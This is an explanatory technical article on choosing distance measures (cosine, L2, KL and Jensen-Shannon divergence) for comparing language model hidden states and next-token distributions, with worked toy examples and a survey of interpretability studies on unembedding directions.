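# Choosing a distance for comparing model representations: hidden-state distances and output-distribution divergences

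## Hidden states, token distributions and four ways to measure a difference

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In doing so, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Much research on how these models work involves comparing hidden states, for example to find out whether a model treats a word the same way in two sentences, or whether its twentieth layer changes anything. These comparisons require a number for how far apart two states are. A researcher can measure the states themselves, as points or arrows in a space of many dimensions, or convert each state into a prediction of the next token and measure how far the predictions differ. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same pair of states, so a researcher needs to know when they disagree and which to trust for which purpose.

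### From text to next-token probabilities

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by giving each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers (48 in this case) then revises the vector at each position. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes a correction, drawing also on the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

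$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's correction. The space in which these vectors lie is the latent space.

Three operations turn the last hidden state $h_L$ into a prediction. The final normalisation (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) rescales the vector. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$, then produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax finally makes the scores positive and divides them by their total, so that they add up to one:

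$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is a point in output space, the set of probability distributions over the next token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A researcher can apply the same three operations to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. The distributions from intermediate layers mostly made sense. Early ones were often nonsense or shallow guesses of the right part of speech, and later ones approached the model's final answer, often well before the last layer.

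A model could perform exactly the same computation while rotating the vector at every layer, in which case the unembedding would turn the middle states into gibberish. The post argues that this doesn't happen because each layer only adds to the vector, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning, and because the usual penalty on large weights in training favours many small changes over a few big ones. It also cautions that the states probably hold information that no list of next tokens will show.

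The lens did worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. Even where its predictions looked sensible, they were biased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution was 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (defined below) from the model's average output distribution.

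They offered two reasons. The logit lens in effect sets all later corrections to zero, but those corrections may be far from zero on average, so the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it normally handles. And the coordinates do drift from layer to layer after all. Their tuned lens therefore inserts a learned adjustment for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

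They fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ by minimising the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, without changing the model. This sharply reduced the bias and improved the predictions across the models they tried. Still, any divergence between predictions at a middle layer depends on the lens as well as the states. A poor lens can create or hide a difference, and a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output.

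### Cosine distance and L2 distance

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine distance runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (right angle) to 2 (opposite directions). It ignores length, so the distance between a vector and its double is 0.

L2 distance is the straight-line distance:

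$$d_{2}(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

L2 distance depends on both the length and direction of the vectors, is zero only when they are identical, and has no upper limit. It also has no natural scale, so a distance of 10 may be large in one model and negligible in another.

Such a measure is a metric in the mathematical sense if it meets three conditions, which Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008) set out in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It must be non-negative, and zero only for identical objects; it must be the same in both directions; and the distance between two objects must never exceed the sum of their distances to a third (the triangle inequality). L2 distance meets all three conditions, but cosine distance violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between the outer two is 1, but their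 distances to the middle one add up to only 0.59. Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that the angle itself is a metric between directions, and so is the L2 distance between the two vectors after both are scaled to length one.

Schubert also states that cosine distance equals half the squared L2 distance between the vectors after each is scaled to length one. If all the hidden states in a study had the same length, cosine and L2 would rank every pair identically, so any disagreement between the two rankings comes from differences in length.

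### KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence

For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over tokens drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the token's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and $P$ gives each a probability of 0.5 while $Q$ gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 1.61 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.64. The first is larger because half the tokens drawn from $P$ are the one that has a probability of only 0.01 under $Q$. Tokens that are very rare under the first distribution contribute little, even if they are several times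 likelier under the second.

KL divergence is unbounded, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ allows (Nielsen, 2019, *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*). Softmax never gives an exact zero, so the divergence between model outputs is finite in principle, though it can be very large. KL divergence is also not a metric, and this has misled people. In the logit lens post, nostalgebraist first plotted each layer's KL divergence from the final output. The plot showed a huge drop after the first layer and then a smooth decline, which nostalgebraist described as the distribution jumping away from the input and travelling towards the output. Readers objected that KL divergence does not measure distance along a path. In an addendum, nostalgebraist plotted the divergence from the input instead, and the jump after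 the first layer was still there but far smaller.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the dependence on order by comparing both distributions with their equal mixture $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the two-token example is 0.19 nats. It can never exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit) because, as Nielsen explains, the mixture $M$ is half $P$ and half $Q$, so no token can be more than twice as probable under $P$ or $Q$ as under $M$.

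Because the JSD has a ceiling, it changes very little once two distributions barely overlap. Suppose $P$ puts all its probability on one token, and $Q$ gives that token a probability of one in a thousand and puts the rest on another token. The JSD is 0.689 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 6.9 nats. If $Q$ gives the first token a probability of one in a million instead, the KL divergence doubles to 13.8 nats, while the JSD rises only to 0.693.

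JSD is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a counterexample whose numbers match the case where $P$ is certain of one token, $Q$ is certain of another, and $R$ splits evenly between them. The JSD between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.69, but the JSDs from $P$ to $R$ and from $R$ to $Q$ add up to 0.43. The square root of the JSD is a metric. Briët and colleagues credit this result to Endres and Schindelin's *A new metric for probability distributions* (2003).

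| Measure | Compares | Ignores | Symmetric | Range | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | hidden states | length | yes | 0 to 2 | no (the angle is, between directions) |
| L2 distance | hidden states | nothing in the vectors | yes | 0 upwards, no limit | yes |
| KL divergence | token distributions | whatever in the states leaves the distributions unchanged | no | 0 upwards, possibly infinite | no |
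| JSD | token distributions | the same as KL divergence | yes | 0 to ln 2 | no (its square root is) |

### Anisotropy and dominant coordinates

The cosine between unrelated hidden states tends to be well above zero, whereas two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle. This is because hidden states tend to share a common direction, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that hidden states are not spread evenly in any layer of BERT, ELMo or GPT-2, three early language models. Newer models are anisotropic too. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the same for SmolLM3-3B and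 the older OPT-6.7B. The average is 0.86 for the small BLOOM-560M. A cosine of 0.95 between two states of Qwen3-8B therefore means that they are less alike than a typical random pair.

A few coordinates often account for most of the average cosine between hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine of random token pairs into each coordinate's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, another early model, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed at least 99 per cent of the average. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their size varies a good deal between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

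A coordinate much larger than the others can distort both cosine and L2 distance. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, though without the first coordinate they would be at right angles. Their L2 distance is unaffected, because the first coordinate is the same in both and cancels in the subtraction. But if the large coordinate varies from token to token, it dominates L2 distance as well. Subtracting the average state removes the constant part of a large coordinate but leaves its variation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar after the mean was subtracted. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer.

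They also tested whether the dominant coordinates affect the model's predictions, by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new output. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the output. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on the output was milder in BERT. A coordinate's size is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output, though large coordinates can still matter. Belrose and colleagues cite work by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing an outlier direction badly hurt performance.

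*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen sentence-embedding models, scoring each measure against labels of sentence similarity. No measure was usefully better than cosine in models where every coordinate held at most one per cent of the variance. In the nine models where a coordinate exceeded that threshold, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation with the labels by about 0.05. This is a single-author preprint about sentence meaning, and it does not show which measure best tracks a model's predictions. Still, checking whether any coordinate exceeds one per cent of the variance is a quick test to run before relying on cosine.

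### Three kinds of comparison

Which of these problems matters most depends on what a researcher compares. The simplest case is two inputs at one layer, such as the same word in two sentences. Both vectors use the same coordinates, and the same lens can convert both to distributions if the researcher wants them. The main danger is the raised baseline, which the researcher can address by reporting the cosine of random pairs from that layer alongside the result.

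Comparing two layers for one input is harder, because a coordinate may play different roles in the two layers. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B, an open research model, introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the variation from then on. The cosine similarity between hidden states before and after that layer could therefore fall mainly because those two coordinates grew. Comparing token distributions has a similar problem, because the lens may work better on one layer than the other.

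Two models may have hidden-state vectors of different dimensions, and then neither cosine nor L2 is defined between them. Even when the dimensions match, coordinate 7 in one model may be unrelated to coordinate 7 in the other, so researchers compare the pattern of similarities within each model or fit a map between the two. Output distributions need no such alignment if the models share a vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues found a KL divergence of only 0.0068 bits between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of about 75. That figure compares how often each model predicts each token overall, so the two could match on it and still disagree about the next token in any given sentence.

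## What the projection to tokens keeps and discards: a worked example

A model with three coordinates and three tokens is small enough to work out by hand, and the measures already disagree in it. Call the tokens A, B and C, and write the unembedding with one row per token. This is the transpose of the layout in the earlier formula, so the logits are now $z = W_U h$:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

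Token A's logit is the hidden state's first coordinate, B's is the second, and C's is always 0. The third coordinate doesn't affect any logit. If we leave out the final normalisation for now, the state (2, 0, 0) gives A a probability of 0.79, and B and C about 0.11 each.

The state (2, 0, 4) is at an L2 distance of 4 from (2, 0, 0), and the angle between them is 63 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.553. But both states give the same distribution, so the KL divergence and JSD are 0. The state (4, 0, 0) is at an L2 distance of only 2 from (2, 0, 0) and points in the same direction, but it raises A's probability to 0.96, which gives a KL divergence of 0.222 nats.

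Adding RMSNorm without a learned scale divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector a length of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73. Both (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) become (1.73, 0, 0), so the divergence between them falls to zero. The state (2, 0, 4) becomes (0.77, 0, 1.55), so it no longer gives the same distribution as (2, 0, 0). The table gives the results in nats, with KL divergence taken from the left-hand state to the right-hand one.

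| States | L2 | Cosine distance | KL | JSD | KL with RMSNorm | JSD with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 4) | 4 | 0.553 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| (12, 0, 0) and (12, 4, 0) | 4 | 0.051 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.026 | 0.007 |

### Four ways a difference disappears

**Unread directions.** Without normalisation, moving the hidden state in a direction at right angles to all the unembedding's rows, such as along the third coordinate here, doesn't change the logits. A real model is unlikely to have a direction that is exactly unread, because it has far more tokens than coordinates, but some directions barely affect the logits. With RMSNorm, even an unread coordinate can make the prediction less certain. The third coordinate of (2, 0, 4) makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm shrinks the first coordinate more, and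 A's probability falls from 0.74 to 0.52.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so shifting every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the three rows were (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), so that the third coordinate contributed equally to every token's logit. Moving from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 4) would then change the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (6, 4, 4), and the probabilities would stay the same. The L2 distance between the raw logits would still be large. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that adding one constant vector to every token's row also never changes the softmax output.

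**Saturation.** Once one token has nearly all the probability, even large changes in the other logits barely change the output distribution. From (0, 0, 0), where the three tokens are equally likely, adding 4 to the second coordinate gives a KL divergence of 1.60 nats. From (12, 0, 0), the same step gives 0.0003 nats, over 5,000 times less, because B's probability only rises from about six in a million to about three in ten thousand. Two models with very long vectors can therefore have similar outputs even when their representations differ. RMSNorm weakens saturation in the toy model because it keeps every logit from exceeding 1.73. Real models have many more coordinates and learned scales, so their logits can still grow large enough to make predictions nearly certain.

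RMSNorm removes a state's length, so it discards the difference between (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), as cosine distance does. (LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it discards any equal shift of them too.) At an intermediate layer, however, length may still affect later predictions. Suppose the next layer normalises its input, as is common, and computes the correction (0, 2, 0) for both states. Adding this turns (2, 0, 0) by 45 degrees but (4, 0, 0) by only about 27. The logit lens therefore gives the two states the same predictions before the correction but different ones after it.

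### KL divergence for small changes

For a small change in the hidden state, a simple formula gives the KL divergence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it for activation steering, the practice of adding a vector to a hidden state to alter a model's behaviour. Leave out normalisation again, and let $A(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, so that $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$. A change $d$ in the hidden state changes the logits by $\delta = W_U d$. Putting both distributions into the definition of KL divergence gives

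$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+d}) = A(z+\delta) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i$$

This is exact. Now expand $A(z+\delta)$ around $z$. The gradient of $A$ is the vector of probabilities $p$, so the first-order term is $\sum_i p_i\delta_i$, which cancels. The matrix of second derivatives is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To second order, then,

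$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+d}) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top W_U^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W_U\, d$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

$$\tfrac12\left[\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i\Big)^2\right]$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. KL divergence is therefore a squared latent distance that counts a change only as far as it moves the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. The variance is zero if no logit changes or all change equally, and it is close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight.

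The approximation works well for small steps in the toy model. From (2, 0, 0) to (2.1, 0, 0), it gives 0.00084 nats, and the exact value is 0.00082. For larger steps, it can be too high or too low. From (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0), it gives 0.335 instead of 0.222. From (12, 0, 0) to (12, 4, 0), it gives 0.00005 instead of 0.0003, because it weights B by its tiny starting probability.

Hidden states at earlier layers need one more factor. If $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the vector that the unembedding reads, then the change arrives there as $Jd$, and

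$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top W_U^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W_U\,J$$

$J$ also includes the final normalisation. RMSNorm removes the component of $d$ along $h$ and divides the rest by the length of $h$, so doubling the length of the hidden state cuts the effect of a given small change to a quarter.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested the formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The tests made small changes to hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. These results, from a single-author preprint, support the formula for small changes, the only case the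 derivation covers. The difference between hidden states from two unrelated sentences may be far too large for the formula to apply.

Unlike L2 distance, which weights all directions equally, the matrix $G$ gives them very different weights. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. Its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly each direction affects the prediction, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, had a median of 2 to 17 per cent of the 768, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2 per cent of 4,096, or about eight directions, but that figure comes from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions and omits any contribution from the rest.

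One guarantee does run from latent space to output space. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, a 2025 paper, bounds the Fisher-Rao distance between two predictions, which is the length of the shortest path between them when each tiny step counts as the square root of twice its KL divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{FR}}(p_h, p_{h'}) \le \frac{\lVert W_U\rVert_2}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert h - h'\rVert$$

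Here $\lVert W_U\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the unembedding stretches any vector. States must give similar predictions if they are close enough together, but even distant states may give the same prediction. How close they must be depends on the unembedding. If the toy model's unembedding rows were 100 times longer, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0) would give a KL divergence of 5.57 nats.

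### Latent distances weighted by the output

L2 and cosine distance depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the toy model stored ten times the second coordinate and multiplied it by 0.1 when computing B's logit. The state (12, 4, 0) would become (12, 40, 0), while (12, 0, 0) would stay the same. The L2 distance between the two states would rise from 4 to 40 and their cosine distance from 0.05 to 0.71, but every prediction would be unchanged, so the KL divergence would still be 0.0003. Park and colleagues show that transforming the unembedding can offset any invertible linear transformation of the hidden states in this way. The argument applies to the vector after the final normalisation, because stretching a coordinate before it would change the length that the normalisation divides by. It also doesn't show that a trained model's coordinates are arbitrary, since training methods such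 as a penalty on large weights can favour some coordinates over others.

Picozzi found that models agreed more in output space than in their middle-layer hidden states. For each of ten models, he measured the distances between its predictions for different contexts in a shared set, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs of contexts in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for middle-layer hidden states. This difference is expected because training pushes every model towards the same next-token probabilities but does not directly push their hidden states to match.

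#### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues looked for a better inner product, the operation from which lengths and angles follow. They wanted concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. The change from English to French and the change from male to female are independent in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assumed that, in a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated. This gave them a family of possible inner products, which they called causal inner products. They had no principle for choosing among the family, so they took the simplest member, which compares unembedding vectors using the inverse of their covariance matrix. The corresponding squared distance between hidden states is

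$$d_C(h,h')^2 = (h-h')^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,(h-h')$$

where $w$ is the row of $W_U$ for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This is the variance of the logit changes again, but with every token weighted equally. It is therefore twice the approximate KL divergence for a model that considers all tokens equally likely.

In the toy model, this distance is 0 between (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 4), 0.94 between (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), and 1.89 between (12, 0, 0) and (12, 4, 0). It discards unread directions and equal shifts, as it should. But it does not depend on the current prediction, so it puts the two saturated states furthest apart even though their outputs are almost identical. The method also applies only to the last layer.

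In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues examined were nearly at right angles to each other under this inner product. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as pairs of languages. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. If so, the right angles are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. The objection doesn't affect the distance formula, which follows from the unembedding alone. Newer work, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still uses this inner product.

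#### Weighting by the current prediction

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, replace the uniform weights with the model's current probabilities. They argue that logit differences are a poor measure of what an intervention does. If another logit rises, the probabilities of "king" and "queen" can both fall sharply while the difference between their logits stays fixed. Their geometry starts from the KL divergence, and for small steps it gives the weighted variance derived above.

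Two hidden states can be averaged before or after the projection to tokens. The midpoint of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) is (2, 2, 0), which gives A and B a probability of 0.47 each and C 0.06. Averaging the two output distributions instead gives A and B 0.49 each and C 0.02, which is also C's probability under each original state. Averaging distributions keeps the most likely tokens of each state, whereas averaging hidden states gives more weight to tokens that are acceptable under both. The mixture in the JSD is an average of distributions, so it generally differs from the prediction of the halfway hidden state.

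Wang and colleagues tested the weighting in practice by steering models towards a different verb form, such as "runs" in place of "run", and measuring the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. They compared steps chosen using $G$ with steps from the same procedure that treated all directions equally. For the same change in verb form, ignoring $G$ increased this divergence by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. The factor was 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B at the early and middle layers, but the difference was not statistically significant at the deepest layer tested in these two models. The test covered only three verb forms, but it isolates the choice of distance because the rest of the procedure was the same.

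Weighting by the current prediction has a drawback when the prediction is confident. Park and colleagues give the example of a state that assigns probability only to words like "father" and "uncle". The covariance of those words' rows doesn't include the direction from "father" to "mother", so a change in that direction counts as almost nothing, even if a larger step would make "mother" likely. They add a small constant to the matrix so that no direction has zero weight. This makes steering possible, but the resulting distance depends on the constant.

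A more basic limit is that all these distances concern the next token at one position. A hidden state may also hold information that later positions use through attention. If that information does not affect the next token, an output-weighted distance gives it no weight, while L2 distance still reflects it.

### How few tokens carry the divergence

JSD is a sum over tokens. If a token has probability $p_i$ under one distribution, $q_i$ under the other and $m_i$ on average, its contribution is

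$$\tfrac12\,p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\,q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

This is never negative, unlike the terms of KL divergence, so we can calculate each token's share of the total. A token's contribution is at most $\ln 2$ times its average probability $m_i$, so tokens that are unlikely under both distributions add very little, however many there are. A likely token can also contribute little. For (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) without normalisation, A has most of the probability in both distributions but contributes only 11 per cent of the JSD. B and C contribute 44 per cent each because their probabilities change by a much larger factor.

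Yan, Wu and Le (2026) looked at these shares in real models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five films and differed only in whether the user hinted at race, gender or age. In five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they measured the JSD between the two distributions for the first token of the answer. In the high-divergence samples they inspected, the top 20 tokens, from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90 per cent of the JSD. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of film titles associated with the group hinted at. The paper gives no figure for low-divergence samples, where the JSD may be less concentrated.

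This concentration makes a large JSD fairly easy to interpret, since a researcher can list the 20 tokens and see what changed, while cosine and L2 distance don't provide such a list. To find the layers that matter most, Yan and colleagues copied the hidden state at one layer from the conversation with hints into the one without, then used JSD to measure how much the output distribution changed. They preferred JSD to KL divergence, which is unbounded, because a title's first token may be likely in one conversation and almost impossible in the other. The choice had only a modest effect on the ranking of layers. Seven to nine of the top ten layers were the same when they used a symmetric version of KL divergence or total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

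Measuring only the first token also misses some differences between the answers. If the model starts its list with "The Godfather" in one conversation and "The Color Purple" in the other, the first token may well be "The" in both, and the JSD at that position can be close to zero.

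## Directions that the unembedding barely reads

In the toy model, one coordinate had no effect on the logits. In a trained model, the weakly read directions may not match single coordinates, so researchers find them with the singular value decomposition. This standard method splits a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each. Several teams have used it since 2024, and their findings seem to conflict. Some describe a small part of latent space that barely affects the next token directly, while one researcher found that changes there alter the prediction several times more than changes of equal length elsewhere.

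### Ranking directions by how far they move the logits

With one row per token, the decomposition of the unembedding is

$$W_U = \sigma_1 a_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in latent space, of length one and at right angles to all the others. Each $a_i$ is a pattern of logit changes, also of length one, with an entry for every token. Moving the hidden state by one unit along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the L2 distance that the logits move. Singular values are never negative, and the numbering runs from the largest to the smallest. For any change $d$, the squared distances add up:

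$$\lVert W_U d\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot d)^2$$

The toy unembedding has singular values of 1, 1 and 0, and the 0 belongs to the third coordinate. In a real model, the directions with the smallest singular values span the quasi-null space, the part of latent space where changes barely affect the logits. The cutoff for this space is a choice, and researchers have included as few as the ten directions with the smallest singular values and as many as the bottom 5 per cent, which is 205 directions in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

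Most researchers who decompose $W_U$ adjust it first. The final normalisation rescales the vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Multiplying these weights into the unembedding ("folding" them in) makes the singular values reflect both the weighting and the unembedding. Some researchers also subtract the average row from every row, which removes any shift that all logits share. Without this subtraction, a direction can have a large singular value and still change no probability. In the variant of the toy model whose third coordinate raises every logit equally, one unit along that coordinate moves the logits by 1.73, compared with 1 for either of the other coordinates.

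Xu (2026) points out in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that once the average row is subtracted from every row of the unembedding, ranking directions by singular value is the same as ranking them by the distance derived from the causal inner product. The ranking therefore weights every token equally.

### Changing confidence through the final normalisation

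Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, computed the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions hardly affect the logits. The shape of the matrix does not force this drop, because there are far more tokens than coordinates.

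Researchers came to study these directions because of a puzzle about individual neurons. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. A neuron is a unit of the feed-forward step that adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. A few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have unusually long output vectors that barely change the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk if they did nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier named these neurons entropy neurons because they seemed to affect the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.

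Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen directions at the bottom of the spectrum. This lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits, as in the toy model. The distribution becomes flatter, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

To test this explanation, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

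When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small assigns a very high probability to its predicted next token. Holding one of the six neurons at its average activation from the first occurrence reduced the output entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron normally limits the model's confidence. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

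The normalisation accounts for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, more than half of the effect comes from direct changes to the logits, even though the neurons write mainly to directions that the unembedding barely reads.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) came across the same part of latent space using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and it was unclear whether these dense latents were a by-product of training. For layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the team measured how much of each latent's input vector lay in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding.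 The share was below 0.2 for 99.6 per cent of latents. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4 per cent were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of all dense latents.

Removing some of these latents from the hidden state changed the output's entropy much more than removing randomly chosen ones, and freezing the RMSNorm divisor reduced this effect. Other latents in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy, so these directions probably do more than regulate confidence.

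Suppose two final hidden states differ only in what an entropy neuron wrote. L2 and cosine distance will detect the difference but won't show that it affects the model's confidence. KL divergence will reflect how the difference flattens or sharpens the output distribution, but only if the calculation includes the final normalisation. Studies that use the logit lens without that normalisation will miss most of the effect.

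### Differences that later layers use

At an intermediate layer, a component of the hidden state with little effect on the logits can still affect what the remaining layers do. Cancedda studied this in LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024). He divided the singular directions of the unembedding into 20 equal bands and removed some of the bands from the hidden state. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a finer version that removes one direction at a time. Cancedda called the last 5 per cent of directions dark, by analogy with dark matter. The initial idea was that a model could use them to keep track of long-range features of a text without disturbing its next prediction, but the experiments suggested a different role.

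Each head in the attention step distributes a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier positions. When none of these positions is relevant, the attention must still go somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first token, which marks the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, Cancedda found that the feed-forward step at layer 3 adds a very long vector to the first token's hidden state, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding barely reads. Heads in many layers depend on this vector to attract their spare attention. It stays in place until the last few layers, which erase it and write a prediction instead.

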